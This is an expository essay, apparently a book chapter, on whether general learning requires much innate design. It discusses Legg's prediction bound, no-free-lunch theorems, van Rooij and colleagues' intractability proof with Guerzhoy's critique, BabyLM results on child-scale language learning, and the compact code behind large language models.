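Could a predictor that does run on a computer be short and nearly as general? Shane Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved that it could not. Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, allowed the predictor unlimited data and computing time. To learn a sequence, it only had to stop making mistakes eventually. The proof takes five steps:

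1. Take any computable predictor p, a program that reads the bits so far and always returns a guess for the next one.
2. Get p's first guess and write down the opposite bit. Feed that bit to p, get its second guess, and write down the opposite again. Continue forever.
3. The resulting sequence makes p wrong at every step, so p never learns it.
4. A program for this sequence needs only p and a short instruction to reverse each guess. If the instruction takes c bits, then K(sequence) ≤ K(p) + c.
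5. Now suppose that p learns every sequence of complexity n or less. It fails on this one, so this one must have a complexity above n. Therefore n < K(p) + c, which means K(p) > n − c.

For example, a simple predictor might predict that each bit will repeat the one before. The sequence that contradicts every prediction is 101010..., a pattern a child would recognise. Making the predictor random doesn't help, because the sequence can always take whichever bit the predictor gives a lower probability.

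Legg also showed that the limit is nearly exact, because some predictor about n + 2log₂n bits long learns every sequence of complexity up to n. It runs all programs of up to n bits side by side and predicts with one that matches the observations. Most of its length is used to store the number of those programs that keep producing output forever. This number determines when the predictor can stop waiting for the rest.

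The theorem sets a lower bound on how complex a general learner must be, whether it is a brain or a machine. Legg extended it to learners that act for rewards, since they must also predict. A learner able to predict every sequence of up to 200 million bits would need a description of about 25 megabytes, which is the top of the range for the brain's share of the genome.

### Why the bound may not apply to people

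However, nobody can learn to predict every sequence up to any large complexity n. Turing expected that nobody could predict the replies of even the 1,000-unit program on the Manchester computer. If people fail on sequences that simple, a machine can match them without this ability, and the theorem then requires it to have very little complexity.

Sequences that only a complex predictor can learn also take an enormous amount of computation to produce. Legg proved that one short predictor learns every sequence whose nth bit some program can produce in fewer than 2ⁿ steps. After seeing n bits, this predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each. It keeps the programs whose output matches the bits seen so far, and uses the first of them in a fixed order to predict the next bit. Wrong programs eventually make a mistake and drop out. The predictor still fails on the sequence whose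 every bit is the opposite of its prediction, but producing that sequence takes more than 2ⁿ steps for the nth bit, so it doesn't contradict the result.

Every process that an animal meets is cheaper than that once n is large. In principle, then, one short learner would be enough for the physical world. But it would be uselessly slow. After only 100 bits of observation, it would have to carry out about

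2¹⁰¹ × 2¹⁰¹ ≈ 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps

to predict the next one. Cotra's estimate for all the nervous systems in evolutionary history was 10⁴¹ operations. Extra design in a real brain may therefore save computation, by directing the search towards the patterns that the world tends to contain. Legg's theorem doesn't show how much design that takes.

If a predictor is fast, the opposite sequence is also fast to compute, because producing it takes little more work than running the predictor. For a learner to face such a sequence, its world would need to contain a copy of the learner and use it to make every guess wrong. A predator may study its prey's habits and exploit a predictable escape route, but it can't run an exact copy of the prey's brain, and most of nature doesn't depend on what anyone predicts.

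Legg also concluded that, in any consistent system of mathematical axioms, nobody can prove that a particular predictor learns all sequences of complexity up to n once n passes a certain level. Legg put that level at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of axioms and computer. People would then build very general predictors mainly by experiment, which is how Turing expected to develop the child machine.

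### No free lunch

Another family of theorems appears to rule out general learners. Suppose there are three pictures, and each either belongs to some category or doesn't. A learner sees the correct answers for two of them and has to guess the third. There are eight ways to label the three pictures. Whichever two answers the learner has seen, two of the eight labellings fit them, one with "yes" for the third picture and one with "no". Averaged over all eight, every method of guessing is right half the time. David Wolpert proved in 1996 that the same holds for any number of examples, so if all possible yes-or-no problems are equally likely, every learner averages 50% on cases it hasn't seen.

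Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, dispute the common conclusion that each kind of problem needs its own specially designed learner. That conclusion would support Tooby and Cosmides's picture of a mind made of separate systems, but the paper argues that the theorem averages over the wrong problems. The theorem treats all labellings as equally likely, and nearly all of them are as patternless as coin tosses. The chance that a random string can be shortened by k bits or more is at most 2^(1−k), which for 100 bits is less than one in 10²⁹.

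Real data are very different. Goldblum and colleagues trained networks to label pictures and used them to compress the correct labels. The compressed file was much smaller than a plain list of the labels, even though it had to include the network, the code to run it and corrections for its mistakes. Random labels could almost never be compressed this much.

They also tested whether one bias could work for unrelated tasks. They turned each row of data tables, on subjects such as flight delays and clicks on advertisements, into a small picture with one pixel per column, and trained convolutional networks on the pictures. The networks still did well on new rows, even though their built-in assumption about images was meaningless for this data. A mathematical guarantee based on how far the trained networks could be compressed came close to explaining their accuracy. A preference for simple rules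 apparently accounted for most of their success.

Some of this preference for simplicity exists before training. Goldblum and colleagues generated sequences using language models with random weights, and simple repeating patterns appeared far more often than they would by chance.

A general learner can also be flexible. Zador used the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 to compare a learner that considers only straight lines with one that allows flexible curves. Goldblum and colleagues combined the two approaches by fitting a flexible curve with a penalty that rises steeply for its more complicated terms. With few data points, this curve did at least as well as a simple one, and with many, it did as well as an unrestricted one.

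Even where different problems call for different learners, choosing among them takes little information. Picking one of 100 million candidates takes 27 bits. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that 20,000 test examples are enough to choose safely, because the winner's test score would be off by less than 3.4 percentage points in over 99% of cases. The candidates can also be short. Goldblum and colleagues cite a nearly state-of-the-art vision model written in 280 characters of code, although, as with the Lion optimiser, that count excludes the much longer software library the code relies on.

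This is a strong answer to the claim that no general learner can exist, but weaker evidence that a simple bias is enough for human learning. How simple something is depends on the language used to describe it. A learner whose internal language suits faces will find a face simpler than one whose language suits arithmetic. If translating between the two languages takes 10,000 bits, that hardly matters to a learner with a billion examples, but it can be decisive for a child with twenty. Goldblum and colleagues also point out that standard networks spend a limited amount of computation on each input, so there are many short procedures they can't carry out.

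### A proof that learning to be human-like is intractable

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, argue that the obstacle is the amount of computation. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect records of what people do in different situations and may use any learning method, present or future. Each situation s is a string of n bits. Out of a set B of possible behaviours, the subset Bₛ contains the ones that people might show in situation s. Dr. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, for which

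Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

A must choose a human behaviour slightly more often than random choice would. For example, if 2 of 100 behaviours are human, random choice succeeds 2% of the time. The required margin ε may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than one divided by some power of n. Dr. Ingenia's method doesn't have to work every time, as long as its chance of success is not negligible.

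The proof uses a second problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies examples with yes-or-no answers and guarantees that either a short, fast program gets every answer right or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to tell which is true. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast method, anyone could run it on the examples and test the resulting program on new ones. If the program did well, a good program would have to exist, and if many attempts failed, there would almost certainly be none. Hirahara (2022) proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* that a version of this task is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would give fast methods for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. So Dr. Ingenia's fast method can't exist unless every problem in NP has one too.

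Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI engineers build in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that seems human in casual tests but fails careful ones.

### What the results of 2026 changed

The argument depends on the assumption that no fast algorithm solves every problem in NP. "Fast" here means polynomial, with a running time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Hirahara's proof uses random choices, so the assumption must also cover randomised algorithms, which makes it slightly stronger than P ≠ NP.

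In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic produced proofs, with versions in the proof-checking language Lean, that a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, is false. The hypothesis held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic problem in NP, must grow exponentially. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that the Lean check of OpenAI's proof covers a slightly weaker time limit than the written paper, but one that still refutes the hypothesis. The new algorithms take less than exponential time but more than polynomial time, so P versus NP remains open. The assumption behind the intractability proof has therefore not been refuted, though confidence in it has slipped a little. Twyman's *Another AI Breakthrough* reports that the complexity theorist Ryan Williams said researchers should now take the possibility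 that P = NP more seriously, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, still thought it unlikely.

The refutation does more damage to van Rooij and colleagues' conclusion that scaling up to human situations would take "astronomical" resources. The surviving assumption implies only that the time grows faster than any polynomial, and such growth rates can differ enormously. For a problem of size 10,000, a time of 2ⁿ means about 10³⁰¹⁰ steps, but a time of 2^√n means about 10³⁰. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the usual reason to expect the faster growth. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026) reports that both new algorithms are purely theoretical, so the refutation doesn't provide a practical method.

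If the remaining assumption also failed, general learners would benefit. Hirahara and Nanashima proved that an efficient counterpart of Solomonoff's predictor exists if problems in NP are easy on average.

### The gap in the proof

The more serious objection doesn't depend on any of these assumptions. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that the proof starts with data about human behaviour, but the step that uses Perfect-vs-Chance works only if Dr. Ingenia's method can learn from any data that a computer can efficiently generate. Data about human behaviour has a great deal of structure. A record of people's chess moves, for instance, reflects the rules of chess. A method might therefore learn from people very well and still fail on the artificial data in the proof.

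Guerzhoy shows the problem with the proof by replacing "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for photographs". The proof would then imply that learning to label photographs is intractable, but networks have done this well since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from light ones. A hard class of problems can contain easy problems, and nobody has shown that learning human behaviour is one of the hard ones.

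Showing that human behaviour includes the hard cases might repair the argument. For example, people can encrypt a message with a secret key, and nobody could learn to predict the output without the key. Guerzhoy replies that people need pen and paper for such work. If the data include the written steps, learning becomes much easier, and if they don't, the task is no longer a natural one. Guerzhoy claims only that the proof leaves open whether learning human behaviour is tractable.

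The hard cases are unusual, as Hirahara's own remarks show. In each of them, a computer can quickly find a rule that fits the data perfectly, using the school method for solving simultaneous equations, but it is hard to decide whether a much shorter program would also fit. The rule found this way needs only about one bit for each bit in the description of a situation. The hard cases therefore arise only when the length limit K is smaller than the description of a single situation, and brains and large networks can hold programs far longer than that.

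Experience with other NP-hard problems also suggests caution about relying on worst-case results. *Respect the P v NP Problem*, a June 2026 post on the Computational Complexity blog, observes that AI and other advances already provide most of the practical benefits people once expected from P = NP, while secret codes remain unbroken. Language models predict what people will write far better than chance, which is at least part of what Dr. Ingenia had to achieve.

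### How evolution managed it

Dr. Ingenia may use any method, so a proof that really covered human thinking would seem to cover natural selection too. Evolution had large but limited resources. Cotra's estimate is 10⁴¹ operations, and even if each one were a blind trial, together they could be expected to find only about 136 bits of design.

A defender of the proof can answer that evolution had an easier task, because it never had to match an existing pattern of behaviour. Whatever survived became human behaviour, and the result could have been different. Similarly, making up a password is much easier than guessing someone else's.

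The answer is good, but it defends the proof by narrowing what the proof covers. The theorem is about imitating people, and van Rooij and colleagues also apply it to human-level abilities. An engineer who wants a machine to discover medicines or manage a company can accept anything that works, as evolution can, and does not need the machine to match what a person would do in each situation.

Children, by contrast, have to match an existing pattern. They learn to behave much like the people around them within a couple of decades, using one brain and a small sample of other people's behaviour. So at least one efficient method exists for the data that humans actually produce. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns methods that work on all data. Children may have an advantage that machines lack. They inherit nearly the same learning system as the people they imitate, so a guess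 that comes naturally to a child probably came naturally to the adults too.

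## A child learning language: how much must be built in

Language is the clearest example of children learning to match the people around them. Nearly every child learns a first language within about five years, without grammar lessons, and many linguists consider this the best evidence that human learning depends on a great deal that is innate. Researchers can also test this claim directly, because they can estimate how many words a child hears and train a machine on the same number.

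### The child's data budget

Children hear between 2 and 7 million words a year, according to Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*. By age 12 that makes 24 to 84 million words, which they round up to 100 million. BabyLM, the competition they organise, contrasts this with Chinchilla, a language model that read about 1.4 trillion words. The ratio is

1.4 × 10¹² / 10⁸ = 14,000.

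At 7 million words a year, a person would need 200,000 years to hear that much.

Estimates of how many words a young child hears are uncertain. *What exactly is Universal Grammar, and has anyone seen it?* assumes eight hours of exposure a day at 3,600 words an hour, which gives 42 million words between the ages of one and five. Warstadt and colleagues use a range that gives 8 to 28 million for the same four years.

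Words are also a small part of what a child takes in. At 10 million bits per waking second, the senses deliver about 300 terabytes in 12 years, while 1.4 trillion words of plain text fill about 8 terabytes. But the extra input probably doesn't explain how children learn grammar from so few words, because children who are blind from birth miss most of it and still learn the grammar of their language.

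Evolution could not have stored the missing text in the genome either. At Nielsen's rate of one bit per letter, or about five bits per word, 1.4 trillion words contain 875 gigabytes of information. That is at least 35,000 times more than the 5 to 25 megabytes of the genome that might describe the brain. Whatever children inherit instead must be far more compact. It could be a better learning rule or a well-chosen prior, for example.

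### The poverty of the stimulus

The linguist Noam Chomsky argued in the 1960s that the prior must be specific to language. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) set out his reasoning in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*. The sentences a child hears fit infinitely many grammars, yet children reliably arrive at the same complicated one. Experience alone can't determine which grammar they learn, so part of the explanation must lie in the learner. Chomsky called this part Universal Grammar, a set of inborn constraints that apply only to language. His argument is known as the poverty of the stimulus.

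The usual example is the English yes-or-no question. "The dog is hungry" becomes "Is the dog hungry?" A child might conclude that the first "is" moves to the front, or that the "is" of the main clause does. Both rules work for short sentences. But for "The dog that is barking is hungry", the first rule wrongly produces "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" Children seldom hear a sentence that would show them which rule is right. Yet when Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama tested three- to five-year-olds in 1987, none of them made this mistake.

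Chomsky was right that the learner must contribute something, since every learner has some prior. His claim that this prior must be specific to language is weaker, because a general preference for simple explanations might be enough. Amy Perfors, Joshua Tenenbaum and Terry Regier tested this idea in 2011 with an idealised learner that weighed the simplicity of a grammar against its fit to the speech one child had heard. The grammars that scored best had phrases nested inside phrases, which is the kind that gives the right rule for questions. However, the researchers supplied the candidate grammars, so the experiment shows that a child's data can favour the right kind of grammar, but not how a child would come up with it.

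Even if Chomsky is right that children have an inborn grammar, its description could be short. Francis Mollica and Steven Piantadosi estimated in 2019 that an English-speaking adult has learned about 12.5 million bits (1.6 megabytes) of information about English, most of it about the meanings of words and very little about grammar. An inborn grammar might therefore have a large effect on learning while adding little to the learner's description.

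### Core knowledge and the well-designed child

The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke argues that more is built in, and that infants begin with several separate systems of "core knowledge" about objects, places, numbers, other people's actions and social partners. The object system, for instance, leads infants to expect things to hold together, move along unbroken paths and affect one another only on contact.

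Much of the evidence comes from timing how long infants look, since they tend to look longer at what is new or unexpected. In 1983 Philip Kellman and Spelke showed four-month-olds a rod that moved back and forth behind a block, with only its two ends visible. When the researchers took the block away, the infants looked longer at two short pieces than at one whole rod, as if they had expected a single object. In a similar test, Alan Slater and colleagues later found that newborns looked longer at the whole rod. The expectation might mature on an inherited schedule, or infants might learn it from four months of looking around.

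John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, turned this idea into advice for engineers in his essay *The Well-Designed Child*. He thought there was no reason for babies to have evolved to start with only their sensations and infer that a world lies behind them, as some philosophers had imagined, since lasting solid objects had existed for as long as animals had. He suggested that designers work out which general facts about the world are worth building into a robot child, such as that objects continue to exist out of sight and that an object's appearance gives only partial information about it.

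This is a good reason to expect built-in knowledge to help, but a learner with enough data might still discover the same facts. The list of what must be built in might also be short. Anirudh Goyal and Yoshua Bengio suggest that a few general principles could account for much of human and animal intelligence. Two of their candidates are that a thought involves only a few concepts at a time, and that most changes in the world have few direct causes. Both these principles and McCarthy's facts about objects would take far less space than the hundreds of special mechanisms Minsky imagined.

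### Language models with a child's supply of words

The BabyLM competition, which began in 2023, has two main tracks. One limits the training text to 100 million words and the other to 10 million, which is about what a child hears in the first two to five years. The organisers supply text that includes talk with children, film subtitles, children's stories and simplified encyclopedia articles.

BLiMP tests grammar with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. The sentences in each pair differ in one grammatical point, and a model is right when it gives the grammatical one the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Individual people score close to 90%, and the majority answer of a group of 20 people scores 96%. Most of the figures below come from Bazin and colleagues. The 2026 figures come from Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, and from *Right Tool, Right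 Job* (2026).

| Model | Words of text | BLiMP score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, a standard design | 100 million | 75% |
| ELC-BERT, winner in 2023 | 10 million | 80% |
| GPT-BERT, winner in 2024 | 10 million | 81% |
| GPT-BERT, winner in 2024 | 100 million | 86% |
| Ten leading entries in September 2026 | 10 million | 67–73% |
| Best English score posted by September 2026 | 100 million | 81% |

The early winners beat Llama 2, a model trained on trillions of words, on most of the competition's tests. But they were trained on the same text many times. ELC-BERT went through its 10 million words more than 2,000 times, or 20 billion words in all. A child who heard 7 million words a year would need almost 3,000 years to hear that many. Since 2025 the organisers have allowed only ten passes through the text, which is probably one reason the 2026 scores are lower.

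The competition now ranks models by their average score on nine tests, which also cover everyday knowledge, tracking moving objects, and resemblance to human reading. Yang and colleagues report that the model leading the 10-million-word track on 8 September 2026 scored 42.25, while the best entry from another team scored 41.80. An autonomous AI research system called Qiushi Engine developed the leading model. All the leading entries are still weak in some of these abilities. They scored between 36 and 41 on a test of physical common sense with two or four choices per question, where guessing would score 37.5.

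Models do worst on the sentences that matter most to Chomsky's argument. Bazin and colleagues found that GPT-2, trained on 10 million words, scored 65% on a test of these constructions. It did hardly better than chance on questions like the one about the barking dog, and training on 50 million words did not help. In earlier experiments, networks trained only on transcripts of talk with children failed to follow the rule that depends on the main clause.

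Bazin and colleagues conclude that the models have neither refuted Chomsky's argument nor shown that Universal Grammar is necessary. That seems right, because a standard network that fails where a child succeeds must lack something, but not necessarily a built-in grammar. The children also had advantages that the models did not, such as hearing tone of voice and seeing what people were talking about.

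Some of what the networks lack may be quite general. Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil (2026), in *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, changed the part of a network that passes information between words. In a standard network, this part passes on each word's features. They added a second channel that carries only how two words relate, along with a marker for where the information came from. The design includes nothing specific to nouns, verbs or clauses, but it improved grammar scores, especially on subject-verb agreement and on limits to which part of a sentence a question can be about. Their best model ranked sixth of 55 in the 100-million-word track. Making the second channel larger didn't improve results further.

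### What one child saw and heard

Text leaves out the scene in which a child hears a word. Wai Keen Vong and colleagues (2024) included it by training a network on recordings from one child, who wore a head camera at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The recordings provided 61 hours of video, about 1% of the child's waking life in that period, and 37,500 transcribed utterances.

One part of the network turned video frames into codes, and another did the same for the words. As in the chick experiments, training made the codes of a frame and an utterance more similar when they came from the same moment. The researchers then gave the network a word such as "ball" and four frames to choose from. It picked the right frame 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet, scored 67%. The network's score fell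 to about 35% on clean photographs of objects that the child had never seen.

A general tendency to link things that occur together is therefore enough for a learner to start matching nouns to objects. The network did not learn grammar, and the researchers gave it speech already divided into written words, while a child has to work out alone where each word begins and ends.

Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake (2024) trained standard networks on 200 hours of video from one child's head camera, without the words. On average, the best networks did 70% as well as a strong network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Recordings from two other children gave much the same result. These networks start with almost no assumptions about objects, so a learner apparently doesn't need Spelke's object system to begin sorting what it sees into kinds. But sorting pictures is a different ability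 from expecting a hidden object to continue existing, and the networks trained on the children's video were less sensitive to objects than the one trained on ImageNet.

Bria Long and colleagues have since recorded several hundred hours of video in many families for a collection called BabyView. Networks improved as they received more of this video, but they still learned less from it than from curated collections of pictures. One possible explanation is that children learn more from untidy experience than these networks do.

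### Moving a short prior into a network

McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, tried to give a network a better starting point. They began with a Bayesian model, a learner whose prior is an explicit list of probabilities for everything it might conclude. This one defined artificial languages by combining a few basic operations, and it gave higher probability to languages with shorter definitions. One such language contains every string of a's followed by the same number of b's. Bayesian models like this learn from few examples but are usually too slow for ordinary text. McCoy and Griffiths transferred the prior as follows:

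1. Draw an artificial language at random from the prior.
2. Let a copy of the network learn the language from examples.
3. Test the copy on new strings from the same language.
4. Adjust the original network's starting weights so that a copy would have done better.
5. Repeat with another language, 25,000 times in all.

The resulting network learned new artificial languages from a few examples. It also learned English from ordinary text, and handled sentences with phrases nested inside phrases better than a standard network did.

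The starting weights are a long list of numbers, but the program that produced them may be a shorter description of them, as with the weights of DeepMind's learning rule. Retinal waves may similarly give an animal's visual system a starting state that has a short description.

*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) argues that the network received a good starting point, not a prior. A prior keeps favouring simple conclusions however long learning lasts, whereas a starting point's influence can wear off. McCoy and Griffiths had stopped training after 6 to 15 passes through the examples. When Well and colleagues trained the network for longer, it fitted its examples more closely but did worse on new strings. The original test had also counted only the 25 most common strings in each language, many of which the network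 had probably already seen.

Well and colleagues then gave the network 1,000 strings of a's and b's, none with more than 16 of each letter. It could tell where a string should end when there were up to 38 of each letter, but failed on all the longer strings they tried. The Bayesian model had learned the rule and would be right at any length. The network generalized beyond its examples but did not fully learn the rule. This weakens the claim that the network acquired the prior, although it did learn quickly from little data.

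A cruder version of the idea uses practice material unrelated to any particular language. In *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026) first trained networks on piano music, artificial grammars or cellular automata, and then on English, Dutch or Chinese. With the best practice material, a network needed only about 60% as much total training material to predict text as well as a network that had no practice. Even random numbers gave a small improvement. But the practice brought no consistent gain on tests of grammar and understanding, and extra English text worked much better than any of the practice materials.

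### Does a machine need a childhood?

The evidence that machines need developmental learning is different for staged growth, a body, social teaching and a long immature period.

Researchers have tested staged growth the most. In 1993 Jeffrey Elman reported that a small network learned an artificial grammar only if it started with simple sentences or a short memory. Douglas Rohde and David Plaut repeated the work in 1999 and found that starting small was unnecessary and sometimes harmful. In the first BabyLM round, 13 teams ordered their training by measures of difficulty such as sentence length or word rarity. Warstadt and colleagues report that most of these teams got no consistent improvement. Ordering by difficulty was still the most popular approach two years later, but in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) found that changes to a model's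 architecture or training signal worked better. Bazin and colleagues report that orderings based on a model's own predictions have a larger effect than orderings people design. Such orderings may bear little resemblance to a child's experience, however.

Training on simple speech has not proved reliably better than training on adult text either. Bazin and colleagues note that GPT-2 scored the same on BLiMP whether it was trained on 4.3 million words of talk with children or as many words of Wikipedia. *Learning from Child-directed Speech in Two-language Scenarios* (2026) found that speech to children helped models judge grammar in a single language, while Wikipedia was better for tasks about meaning. Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Qwenfant*, got better results from text that a large language model had summarised and translated, and their entry led the multilingual track when they submitted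 it. But the model that prepared the text was trained on far more language than any child hears, so this isn't learning from a child's data alone.

The evidence for staging is better in vision. Saber Sheybani and colleagues (2023) trained networks on head-camera video from infants of different ages and found that they learned most when they began with video from the youngest. The youngest infants move little, so their view is simple and changes slowly. The advantage therefore comes from the order of the video, which an engineer can arrange without building a machine that grows.

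The best-known evidence that a learner needs a body comes from an experiment with kittens. In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein linked pairs of kittens so that one walked around while the other rode in a basket and saw much the same things. The kittens that rode could not use sight to guide their paws or avoid a drop, but they recovered after a few days of moving freely. An animal apparently has to move itself to learn how sight and movement fit together, and a robot might too.

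The evidence that a body helps with language is much weaker. *Consensus Paper*, a review of embodied language learning, argues that physical experience gives children a basis for the meanings of words, but acknowledges that researchers either haven't found such effects in younger children or haven't looked for them. Pictures, a modest substitute for a body, have not helped much in BabyLM. In 2024, no entry trained on pictures and text beat the organisers' own models, and the only such entry in 2025 also fell short. Charpentier and colleagues suspect that the ready-made picture codes they supplied may be partly to blame.

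Children need other people who use language, but they may not need deliberate teaching. Foushee and Srinivasan (2024), in *Infants who are rarely spoken to nevertheless understand many words*, studied infants in Tseltal Maya families, where adults seldom talk to babies. The infants knew common nouns, and also greetings that they could only have learned by overhearing. But Jim, a hearing child of deaf parents, heard English mostly from television and spoke it poorly until an adult began to talk with him regularly. Overhearing people in the same room may work because a child can see what they are doing and why.

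Attempts to give language models a teacher have had modest results. In the 2025 BabyLM round, teams could let a larger model correct or grade what their own model wrote. The winner used grades for coherence, readability and creativity as rewards, and slightly outscored the organisers' model for that track. But Charpentier and colleagues conclude that this kind of interaction is less effective than training on ordinary text. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) reports that neither conversational data nor reinforcement learning modelled on child development was enough to make a model communicate well.

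A long immature period gives a child time to collect data. A child who hears 3,600 words an hour for eight hours a day takes nine and a half years to hear 100 million words. A computer can read that many in less than a day, so a machine that learns from text doesn't need years to collect its data.

Immaturity might also matter because young brains change more easily. People find a second language harder to learn after early childhood, and those who stop hearing their first language after that age usually keep it. *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether any learner would develop such a critical period from learning alone. Language models did not, but the researchers produced one by adding a penalty partway through training that imitated the brain's declining ability to change.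 The human critical period may therefore follow an inherited timetable. An engineer can leave this timetable out, or imitate it if a machine needs to protect old skills while it learns new ones.

These experiments mostly test what helps a learner with little data. None of them shows that a childhood is necessary even for learning from little data, and imitating childhood has brought only small gains in learning from text. But no machine has yet matched a child when given only as many words as a child gets, so some untested combination of a body, social interaction and inherited structure might still be essential to learning so efficiently.

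Whether a machine needs a childhood to reach human-level ability is a separate question, because its builders can often supply more data. Models trained on trillions of words never had a body, a caregiver or an infancy, so none of their abilities can require one. Efficient learning matters most where more data doesn't exist. For some of the 45 or more languages in BabyBabelLM, a collection of texts suitable for children, researchers have gathered only about a million words. A model for one of those languages has to learn from fewer words than a child hears in a year, unless it can transfer most of what it needs from other languages.

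## Large language models: a short learner and a vast body of data

Developers trained large language models on far more data than any person could read in a lifetime, and these models are the most capable artificial learners so far. People wrote the training code, so the size of the learner is much easier to measure than in an animal.

### How the learner works

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, spent about a decade reducing this kind of learner to its essentials. Karpathy (2026), in *microgpt*, presents a single file of 200 lines that trains a small GPT, the type of network behind ChatGPT, on a list of 32,033 first names. The training works as follows:

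1. Divide the text into tokens. In this script each letter is a token, while large models use about 100,000 different word pieces.
2. Show the network the tokens so far. It gives every possible next token a probability.
3. Calculate the error, −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next.
4. Work backwards through the calculation to find each weight's gradient, which is how much the error would change if that weight rose slightly.
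5. Move every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. This is gradient descent.
6. Repeat with more text.

The script uses 27 tokens: the 26 letters and a marker for the start and end of a name. Before training, the network does no better than guessing, with an error of log 27 ≈ 3.3. After 1,000 steps the error is about 2.37, roughly what it would be if the network were guessing among 11 equally likely tokens. It can then generate new names such as "karia" and "alerin".

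The network starts with random weights and few assumptions. Its main built-in mechanism is attention, which lets each token collect information from earlier ones. The network computes two lists of numbers for each token, a query and a key. The better a token's query matches an earlier token's key, the more information it receives from that token. Nothing in the design refers to nouns, objects or people.

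Training on ordinary text, or pretraining, produces a system that continues documents. To turn it into an assistant, developers apply the same procedure to selected conversations and then add reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a question, and a checker scores them, for instance by running a program the model has written. In its basic form, the rule for changing the weights is

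Δw = η (r − r̄) ∇log P(answer),

where r is an answer's score, r̄ is the average score, P is the probability the model gave to that answer, and η sets the size of the step. If 3 of 10 answers pass, the average is 0.3. The rule makes each passing answer more likely, with a strength of 0.7, and each failing answer less likely, with a strength of 0.3. It adds only a few lines to the program, because the code for calculating gradients is already there.

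### The learner, the weights and the text in bits

Karpathy's file is about 9 kilobytes, or 72,000 bits, including its comments. Other programmers have made it smaller. Caruzzo's *attogpt* fits a GPT program on 52 punch cards of 80 characters each, or about 25,000 bits at six bits per character.

These programs are too slow for serious use. Karpathy's earlier project, nanoGPT, can train a copy of the smallest GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million weights. It has about 600 lines, but it relies on PyTorch, a software library with well over a million. If a large model's training code and the library code it needs came to a million lines, they would take up 45 megabytes at 45 bytes per line, as in Karpathy's script. Compression might reduce that to about 10 megabytes.

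A model with a trillion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 2 terabytes. Suppose it learned from 15 trillion tokens averaging four letters each. That text would take up 60 terabytes at eight bits per letter.

| Item | Bits |
|---|---|
| Caruzzo's punch cards | 25,000 |
| Karpathy's script | 72,000 |
| nanoGPT, without libraries | 216,000 |
| The part of the genome that might describe the brain | 40 million to 200 million |
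| A million lines of training code, uncompressed | 360 million |
| A trillion weights | 16 trillion |
| 15 trillion tokens of text | 480 trillion |

The weights are more than 200 million times as long as the script. At Nielsen's rate of one bit of information per letter, the text contains about 60 trillion bits, nearly four times what the weights can hold, so the network can't store all of it.

The weights of Karpathy's small network take up more space than the code and data that produce them. At Python's usual precision, its 4,192 weights take 34 kilobytes. With a small change, the 9-kilobyte script could reproduce them from about 7 kilobytes of names, because it uses only 1,000 of the names and fixes the starting point of its random number generator.

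Like the count for Lion, these counts leave out what the programming language supplies. This omission matters for a program of 25,000 bits, but it hardly affects a comparison with trillions of bits.

### Which length to compare with Nielsen's thousand lines

Nielsen predicted in *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* (2015) that nobody would ever find a program of up to a thousand lines that implements artificial intelligence, by which he meant abilities that match or exceed human thinking. He also doubted that any easily described neural network could achieve it.

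If the program has to be intelligent as soon as it starts, the weights count as part of it, and Nielsen was right by a huge margin. Carlini, a security researcher, wrote about 3,000 bytes of C code that can run GPT-2, but only with the file of weights, which is far larger.

But the argument from evolution is about the learner, and the weights are what it learns, so the choice is between the short script and the full training system.

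The script arguably contains the whole algorithm. Karpathy says that "everything else is just efficiency", which is mostly fair, since libraries like PyTorch do the same mathematics on many numbers at once. However, the script takes about a minute on a laptop to do some 200 million operations. At that speed, the 10²⁶ operations of a large training run would take about a trillion years. The short program is logically deep, in Bennett's sense, and a practical learner needs extra design to finish the work in a reasonable time.

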